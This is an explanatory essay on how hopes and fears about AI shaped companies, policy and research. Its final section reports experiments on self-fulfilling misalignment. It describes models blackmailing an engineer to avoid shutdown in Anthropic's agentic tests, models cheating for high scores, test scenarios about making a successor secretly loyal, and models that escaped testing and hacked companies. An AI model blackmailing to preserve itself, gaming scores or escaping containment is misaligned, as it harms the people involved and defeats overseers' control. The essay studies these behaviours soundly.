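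A premortem takes perhaps an hour, so it can be worthwhile even if it prevents few failures. It is less useful if everyone on the team shares the same blind spot, or if the leader files the list of possible failures and changes nothing. It needs an attitude close to the one a software engineer describes in *Lessons from a Pessimist*. He expects things to go wrong but wants them to work, and he contrasts this with a destructive pessimism that leaves people feeling powerless.

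### The price of too much caution

Optimists reply that pessimists make mistakes too, but that those mistakes are harder to notice than disasters because nobody can see the inventions that caution prevented.

Optimists' favourite example from AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Critics accused it of scaremongering for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 now looks very weak, and the fears about it look excessive.

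The false alarm also did little harm, since it delayed a research model by nine months. If a real disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to raise the alarm whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, even if most alarms prove false. The weakness of this argument is that each false alarm makes people a little less likely to listen to a true one. Anyone who remembers the fuss over GPT-2 has some reason to discount the next warning from an AI company.

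Nuclear power is a better example for the optimists. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal, and had caused several hundred times fewer. This supports Andreessen's complaint about excessive caution. But high construction costs also held nuclear power back, and some of the caution helped make reactors safe.

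Optimists can make a similar case about people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists some who did a lot of good against the judgement of those around them. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. The essay argues that society already punishes dissent heavily and shouldn't add another reason to conform.

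Bostrom and his co-authors concede much of this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They say it isn't clear that following their advice would have improved history. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that a push towards independence did them good.

In the earlier version, Bostrom and colleagues add that centuries of bold inventions could amount to one large bet on science and technology that has gone well so far, rather than many separate successes. If so, past inventions are weaker evidence about the next one than optimists suppose, just as 24 safe Shuttle flights were weak evidence that the 25th would be safe.

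The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a project. Suppose a reactor has a true value to the world of +1, and each of five independent bodies can stop it. The chance that at least one wrongly does so is 58%, and the most pessimistic body effectively decides. Reactors face something like this, since regulators, courts and local governments can often each stop one. In AI, a company can usually launch a new system without its rivals' consent, which gives the most optimistic company the final say. But a worldwide limit on AI would need every major power to join, so a single government that was too pessimistic about the agreement could block it.

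## What worried and hopeful technologists have built

People worried about AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and others who share their worry want governments to shut down those companies' work. Hopeful people have paid for new chips and election adverts. An outlook plainly affects what people set out to do, but it is harder to tell whether it changes what gets built, because people with other motives might have built the same things at about the same time.

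### Joy's proposal to give up research

In 2000, Bill Joy proposed what he called "relinquishment". He modeled it on the abandonment of biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and many other countries gave up under a treaty three years later. Inspectors would check that laboratories complied, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct and refuse dangerous work.

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had tunnel vision. They argued that technology and society shape each other, so nobody can predict the future by looking at the technology alone. Genetically modified food, for example, had seemed unstoppable until consumers and campaigners turned against it.

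Governments did not take up Joy's idea. In 2003 the US Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The self-copying machines he feared have not appeared, which somewhat supports Brown and Duguid. But that is mainly, it seems, because such machines are very hard to build, so society never had to show that it could adjust to them.

Joy was still worried, but he began helping to pay for protection. He joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005, and a year later the firm launched a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and biological attacks.

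### Companies founded out of worry

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

OpenAI's founders expressed the same worry more diplomatically in their founding announcement that December, which Conn (2015) reproduced in full in *OpenAI Announced*. They wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used ...". They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. It would be a non-profit, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, of which the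 founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

That last expectation was badly wrong, and much of the rest changed with it. Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 this became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider its mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the original mission still guides all its work. But Fortune (2026) reported that the non-profit kept only a 26% stake, slightly less than Microsoft's, and that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years. The most recent version doesn't mention safety. The wording of a tax filing is weak evidence of what engineers do, but the change in ownership is substantial.

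Anthropic began as a reaction to OpenAI. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say that Anthropic's seven founders worried about safety at OpenAI and didn't trust its leaders with such a powerful technology. Some add that Altman and Dario Amodei didn't get on. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Its reasoning was much like Altman's in 2015: if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful people should be among those who build it.

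Critics say this reasoning has produced two more competitors and a faster race. Altman made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" because his warnings had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

The events of 2022 support the critics up to a point. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. After OpenAI, a company founded by people worried about AI, launched ChatGPT in November, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed out a competitor within months. But Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and several firms were training larger and larger versions. Somebody would have released a popular chatbot eventually, and nobody knows how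 much sooner it happened because of OpenAI.

Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. A race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's defenders can take this as proof that restraint by one careful firm achieves little, while its critics can answer that OpenAI was also supposed to be a careful firm.

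The two sides would have to settle whether a careful company reduces risk by entering the race to superintelligence more than it adds risk by making everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a careless company builds the first superintelligence and 15% if a careful one does. If a careful company enters the race and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 25% to 21.7%, or 3.3 percentage points. But its entry may also make everyone hurry. If that adds more than 3.3 points to the risk, whoever wins, the world would be safer had the careful company never existed. A founder who is optimistic about their own carefulness will overestimate the gain, and the extra haste is easy to overlook because it happens mostly at other companies.

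### A promise to pause

Anthropic hoped to influence its rivals by example, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". Its main tool was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of if-then commitments. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

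In February 2026 the company removed the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with pushing its staff to build classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic switched on this level of protection in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for this, because the British government had also asked the companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

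Other parts of the plan failed. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, it would be obvious enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. But its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and those results did not settle how dangerous they were. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it had not shown that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments moved slowly. The safeguards for future models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a policy research organisation, judged that security good enough to keep out the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

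Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Worried people fear that situation most, and it is perhaps also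 the most likely.

Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer for the rocks, and a pause commitment is likewise most useful when a company's managers no longer want to keep it. Still, a promise the company expected to break would have been worse than none, since governments might have relied on it.

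Anthropic kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.3 by late May, according to the company's list of versions. In June it called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reported. Asking for this collective option is consistent with dropping its own promise in February if the company believes that its rivals can be restrained by law but not by its example.

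Many former allies were unconvinced. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused AI companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

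Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, signed the statement alongside Steven Pinker, who thinks such worries are preposterous. So did several leaders of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. The wording helps explain how people with such different views could sign it. One of the charges is that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which fits two nearly opposite complaints. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of lobbying to *weaken* safety bills. David Sacks, who did not sign, claims that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, according to Fortune (2026).

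Signatories therefore needn't agree about what Anthropic should have done, or whether the world would be safer without it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still trying to show that careful development can succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the same reporter that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. These views are more compatible than they sound, because the company that leads the field is the most likely to cause a disaster simply by reaching dangerous systems first, even if it is more careful than the others.

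Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the policy focused on the wrong risks from the start. She says Anthropic paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to harm from existing systems. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and hackers used it to steal data from the Mexican government.

### From alignment research to a treaty

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, has changed course several times. When it began in 2000, under another name, he wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner, but around 2003 he turned to the alignment problem. MIRI's own history describes a period of building communities of people interested in existential risk, followed by mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason and, from 2017 to 2020, a more engineering-heavy approach.

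According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute turned from research to policy and communications because it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. One reader of MIRI's announcement wondered whether its staff, probably recruited for their technical skill and their optimism about solving alignment, could do such different work.

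Some worried technologists have proposed detailed limits on AI development. In their 2025 bestseller, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be able to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That November, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would cover models trained with just over a twentieth as much computing.

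The plan concentrates on chips because they are hard to hide. Very few companies can make them, and a large data centre uses as much power as a city. Algorithms are much harder to control. As they improve, developers can build an equally capable system with less computing, so a fixed limit would become weaker every year. The draft therefore restricts research that would make training more efficient. This revives Joy's idea of relinquishing knowledge and adds hardware inspections.

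No government has adopted anything like it. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused, and Musk, who signed it, had incorporated his own AI company two weeks earlier. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, and more than 100,000 people signed it.

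The idea of slowing down has spread within the industry, though. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported on an open letter in the summer of 2026 that called for controlling the pace of AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, almost half of them from Anthropic. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed. It's hard to say how much of this MIRI caused, because that summer AI models had also escaped from their testing environments and hacked real companies, which illustrated the risks more vividly than a book would.

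### Speeding up defence

In 2002, Nick Bostrom suggested an alternative to stopping, called differential technological development. Even if society can't prevent a dangerous technology, it may be able to slow down technologies that increase existential risk and speed up those that protect against it, so that the protective ones arrive first. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists before the engineered virus does.

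Vitalik Buterin turned this into a programme in November 2023, partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that technology has been enormously good for people, but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. He wants more defences that don't give anyone power over everyone else, such as clean indoor air, secure software, and Community Notes, the system on Musk's social network X that publishes a correction when users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

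In January 2025 he addressed an obvious weakness in his plan, that superintelligence might arrive before the defences are ready. He proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. As a last resort, he suggested building AI chips that work only if international bodies approve them every week. Governments could then impose a pause by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

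Defensive technology has attracted some funding. Balvi, a fund Buterin started with cryptocurrency, pays for research on vaccines and airborne disease. Entrepreneurs First, an investor based in London, has run a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. But Balvi and Community Notes both predate the term d/acc. Buterin named work that people were already doing, and may have brought in new founders and donors. Nothing built under the label so far would do much to protect against a misaligned superintelligence.

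Some technology can also be used for both attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, which may be the company that wrote the software or a criminal. The programme can still work, because developers can give defenders early access, but someone has to control who gets the technology as well as encourage people to build it.

### Money behind acceleration

Verdon's company, Extropic, designs chips that use the natural random noise in circuits to do some AI calculations with much less energy. It raised about $14 million in 2023 and showed prototypes in 2025. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has invested far more, across the whole AI industry. Although Andreessen is hopeful about AI, in 2024 his firm joined a $1 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded to put safety first. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder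 of Skype who has worried about extinction from AI for years, led the first large funding round in 2021 for Anthropic, which now leads the race to build advanced AI.

Most of the capital for AI has come from companies outside both camps. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have each spent or invested many billions of dollars, and the prospect of profit is enough to explain this. Accelerationists have had a clearer effect on politics. In 2024 a16z and others opposed a California bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed a milder law based on transparency.

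Both sides then tried to win elections. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported in 2025 that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The main network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. Anthropic backs the opposing network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the company's contribution at $40 million.

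The accelerationists got little for their money. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million in a New York primary against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive congressional races it entered, and its wins came mostly in safe seats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. On the same day, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

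This is weak evidence that warnings about AI defeated its boosters, because Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives and pro-AI groups had spent most of their money supporting Republicans. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats by late October. As a rough check, the Democrats Public First supported won and its Republicans mostly lost, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which side's AI money they received.

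The ballot measures are more interesting because they had no party labels. They look like the kind of social reaction Brown and Duguid had in mind when they answered Joy. But people voting on data centres are usually thinking about their electricity bills and the building next door, and a company that loses a vote in Ohio may build in Texas instead.

People who want AI built quickly can still want to control a particular model once it exists. Sacks advised a president who repealed his predecessor's main order on AI safety, and Anthropic complained in February that safety had gained no real traction with the federal government. Yet in June the same administration ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

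### Similar fears, different plans

If people chose their plans by how dangerous they thought AI was, the strategies in this table would change steadily from top to bottom.

| Who | Estimated risk | Can people solve alignment in time? | Can anyone restrain rivals? | What they do or propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope | About 1% (takeover) | Yes, fairly easily | Little need to | Keep developing AI; Belrose argues that a pause would backfire |
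| Buterin | 12% | Uncertain | Perhaps, for a year or two | Fund defensive technology, with a pause in reserve |
| Christiano | About 20% (takeover) | Perhaps, with enough research | Partly, through testing and rules | Developed alignment methods, then led research at a government institute |
| Amodei | Up to 25% | Probably, by studying the best models | Only if governments act | Build advanced AI and press for regulation |
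| Yudkowsky and Soares | Above 95% (Yudkowsky) | No | Possibly, by treaty | Stop |

Risk estimates do matter at the extremes. Nobody who puts the risk at 1% wants a worldwide shutdown, and someone who is almost certain of disaster has no good reason to build advanced AI. But the table shows three quite different plans among those with estimates between 12% and 25%. Attendees of the February summit gave a median of 25%, about the same as Amodei, but ranked advocacy and policy well above technical research.

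The middle columns explain the differences better. Someone who thinks that alignment is solvable and rivals can't be stopped will want careful people to build advanced AI first, as OpenAI's founders did. If they think governments can restrain those rivals, regulation makes more sense to them. Someone who expects alignment to take too long but thinks a treaty is possible will campaign for a halt. Someone who doubts that either alignment or a treaty will come in time can still build defences, or may give up. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes safety advocates as divided over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead.

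Two people with the same p(doom) can still choose different plans, as we can see by extending the earlier calculation. In it, a careful company lowered the risk from 25% by 3.3 percentage points, leaving aside any extra haste. Now suppose that a treaty would cut the risk from 25% to 2%. Someone who thinks a campaign has a 2% chance of winning a treaty values the campaign at 0.02 × 23, or about half a point, and should join the company. Someone who gives it a 30% chance values it at 6.9 points and should campaign. Campaigning becomes the better choice when the chance is above about 14%. Because the two people disagree about diplomacy, arguing about superintelligence would not resolve their disagreement.

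People's jobs can also shape their beliefs. Someone with a large salary and valuable shares in an AI company has an incentive to believe that alignment is solvable and that the race can't be stopped, just as a professional campaigner has an incentive to believe in treaties. The table alone doesn't show whether beliefs shaped jobs or jobs shaped beliefs. MIRI is clearer evidence that beliefs affect work, because its staff were extremely worried both before and after 2024, and changed their work when they changed their minds about tractability. Anthropic's change in February is harder to interpret. The company had lost hope of quick help from governments, but it was also a much larger business than in 2023, with more to lose from a pause.

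### What customers would have paid for anyway

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the most widely used invention of people who worry about AI. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, wanted a way to teach machines goals that nobody can write down exactly. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. A program learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot practised whatever that program scored highly. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

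The same method turned out to make language models useful. A model fresh from pretraining continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. Research into controlling AI had helped to create ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of that year and which started the rush.

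Companies would almost certainly have found a similar method even if no one had feared extinction. Academics had trained software agents with human feedback since at least 2009. In 2021 Google researchers taught a model to follow instructions by training it on many tasks phrased as instructions, without using comparisons between answers. Customers want systems that do as they ask, so firms would have kept working on the problem until they solved it. The worried researchers may have brought the method, its benefits and the race forward by a year or two.

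Commercial need also shapes what such methods produce. A system trained on people's approval learns to do what they approve of, including flattering them. Customers complain more often about a model that ignores them than about one that agrees with them too much, so a company that listened only to customers would wrongly fix the first problem before the second.

The classifiers against biological weapons are stronger evidence that worry affects what gets built. Hardly any customer pays for them, and some find them annoying. An early version that Anthropic tested in 2025 cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to about 4%, but it took almost 24% more computing to run. Fear of lawsuits or a government ban might eventually have led a company to accept the extra computing, probably after an attack. Anthropic had the classifiers running before any such attack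 because a policy written two years earlier required it.

Tests for hidden aims are a similar case. A bank that buys a chatbot will check whether it gives the right interest rate, but usually won't check whether it behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored. People worried about an AI takeover developed most of the tests for that, and companies now run them on models used by customers who have never heard of the problem. If AI agents start to deceive the businesses that use them, there will be a market for these tests, and they will be available sooner because people worried about a takeover.

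## Whether gloomy writing about AI makes AI systems behave worse

Pessimists may also shape AI systems more directly, because developers train those systems on what pessimists write. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Some of that text describes machines that lie, grab power and kill people. A model that has learned to expect this behavior from AI might behave the same way when its prompt identifies it as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is strong, a warning about AI could do harm even if every human reader responds to it sensibly.

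### Where the idea came from

A language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because predicting the next line of a play requires keeping track of who is speaking and what that character would say. Developers then use post-training to make the model act as a helpful assistant. From 2022 on, several online essayists argued that this assistant is one more character, which the model pieces together partly from what people have written about AI. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in a 2025 essay on self-fulfilling misalignment that writing about AI behaving badly could therefore make models behave worse.

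Models can pick up behaviour from descriptions of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes another experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on invented articles that said it constantly cheated to get high scores. It then cheated more than a version trained on articles that said it never cheated, but post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the cheating.

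The effect has also appeared by accident. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, and the company had to take extra steps to stop it. But these cases involve text about a particular model, or text that researchers added late and in bulk, so they don't show that gloomy books and films in general have the same effect. Turner himself told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

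### The Tice experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model learned from roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the models differed in what this text contained about AI.

The researchers first built the test by giving Claude Opus 4.5 blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety and having it write 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned option always offers a temptation, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down.

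For each of 2,671 of the questions, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents included news articles, research papers, film plots and science fiction passages. Tice and colleagues made no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to them.

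They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and counted how often it picked the misaligned action, averaging over eight versions of the prompt.

| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
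| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect was just as large on questions that no document had covered. Text about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points on questions the documents covered, and not at all on the others. Random guessing would produce the misaligned choice half the time, so even a rate of 51% is little evidence of hostility.

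The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary gloomy writing does harm, since the filter cut misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, hopeful as well as gloomy, along with unflattering mentions of other intelligent non-humans. The improvement may have come partly from the model knowing very little about AI.

Extra bad examples did little harm compared with how much good ones helped, possibly because the web already has plenty of stories about murderous computers but few detailed accounts of an AI facing a hard choice and getting it right. In many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it, so the model still learned what the danger was.

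All four models then went through the same post-training, on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with the good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the matched questions, against 34% for the ordinary one. The model with the bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, bad examples added only near the end of pretraining left a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour.

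Adding good examples slightly lowered the model's scores on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. The ordinary model averaged 49%, the filtered one 48% and the one with good examples throughout 45%. Adding good examples only at the very end took about a tenth as many of them, and that model averaged 47%. This was also nearly as effective as adding them throughout, with 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training compared with 13.2%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

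### Larger models and more realistic tests

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent with access to someone's email, which a model of this size can't do competently. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to get closer to that kind of use with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, without any safety training.

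On Tice's own questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversation tests, including one that used real ChatGPT exchanges likely to draw out deception, the versions trained on good and on bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tasks for agents, such as coding problems that could be passed only by cheating, the three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about misbehaviour might help a model learn to avoid it, however the stories end. If so, gloomy writing may be harmless or even slightly useful.

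Anthropic reached a different conclusion two months later, when it tried to explain the results of a 2025 test. In the test, models learned from a fictional company's emails that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that earlier models sometimes blackmailed him, in up to 96% of trials for Claude Opus 4.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this to a gap in post-training. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it gave little guidance for acting as an agent with software tools. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other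 than Claude.

They then wrote stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The stories and documents about the constitution together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

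This is good evidence that text about AI can affect what an agent does, at least in a simulated office. It is weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because positive stories might have helped whatever the cause. A model could also have learned the behavior from ordinary fiction, where people often lie and make threats to save themselves. The researchers didn't test whether removing science fiction from the training data would reduce the blackmail.

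Anthropic was less careful on social media, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, asks why the company couldn't take responsibility instead of blaming everything humanity has written. Anthropic accepted more of the responsibility in its technical account, which identifies the gap in its own training. It also found a remedy other than stories. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size that closely imitated the test.

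The two companies' results may be compatible. OpenAI followed its documents with training unrelated to safety, while Anthropic's later training had the same aim as its documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first learned from different accounts of their intended values. Text about AI may therefore matter most when later training can be interpreted in more than one way.

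In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can overturn what models learn from text about AI, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns shipping jobs to crews, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow the charter, and then on 8,192 sample decisions in which both methods gave the same answer. When the two methods later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 sample decisions to favour the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%.

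A model that had learned to prefer profit was also easy to change with later training. The experiment used an artificial world, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones. Still, if so little later training can undo the effect of hundreds of millions of tokens about good behaviour, it can probably undo the effect of a lot of gloomy writing too.

Researchers also disagree about timing. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments, based on a set of written values, into about 10% of their models' training documents. Comments spread throughout pretraining led to better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but comments added only at the end didn't. The advantage of starting early grew from about four percentage points to 19 when they moved to a larger model with more training. This conflicts with Tice's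 finding that late additions work nearly as well. It also leaves open the possibility that text matters more as models grow, although even the larger model had only three billion parameters.

### Whether worried authors should write less

Some people conclude that pessimists should keep quiet. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has often heard this argument and says its own writing makes little difference.

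A rough calculation suggests that a single gloomy book has little effect. Tice's documents about bad AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as 42,000 books of 100,000 words each. Together they raised misaligned choices by six points on closely matched questions. If every book contributed equally, one more would add less than 0.0002 of a point. A famous book would add more because other people quote and discuss it, but it would need an enormous number of imitators to matter.

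AI Futures Project also argues that post-training shapes a model far more than pretraining does, and points out that Claude 4 mostly doesn't behave like the Terminator. The blackmail results are an exception, and suggest that pretraining matters where post-training has left a gap. Developers are responsible for closing that gap, which is much easier than changing what novelists write about robots.

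In "Should we avoid talking about AI dangers", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a plan which works only if nobody on the internet criticises it is a bad plan. They add that any AI clever enough to be dangerous could work out for itself that resources are useful. This second argument is about superintelligence and doesn't cover today's agents, which might blackmail someone because the situation resembles a familiar story.

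If people stopped writing about the dangers of AI, governments and the public would hear less about a risk that many experts take seriously, while the existing films and novels would stay in the training data. Silence would also make the remedy harder to produce, because the documents that cut misaligned choices to 9% came from Tice's test questions, which came from safety writing such as *AI 2027*.

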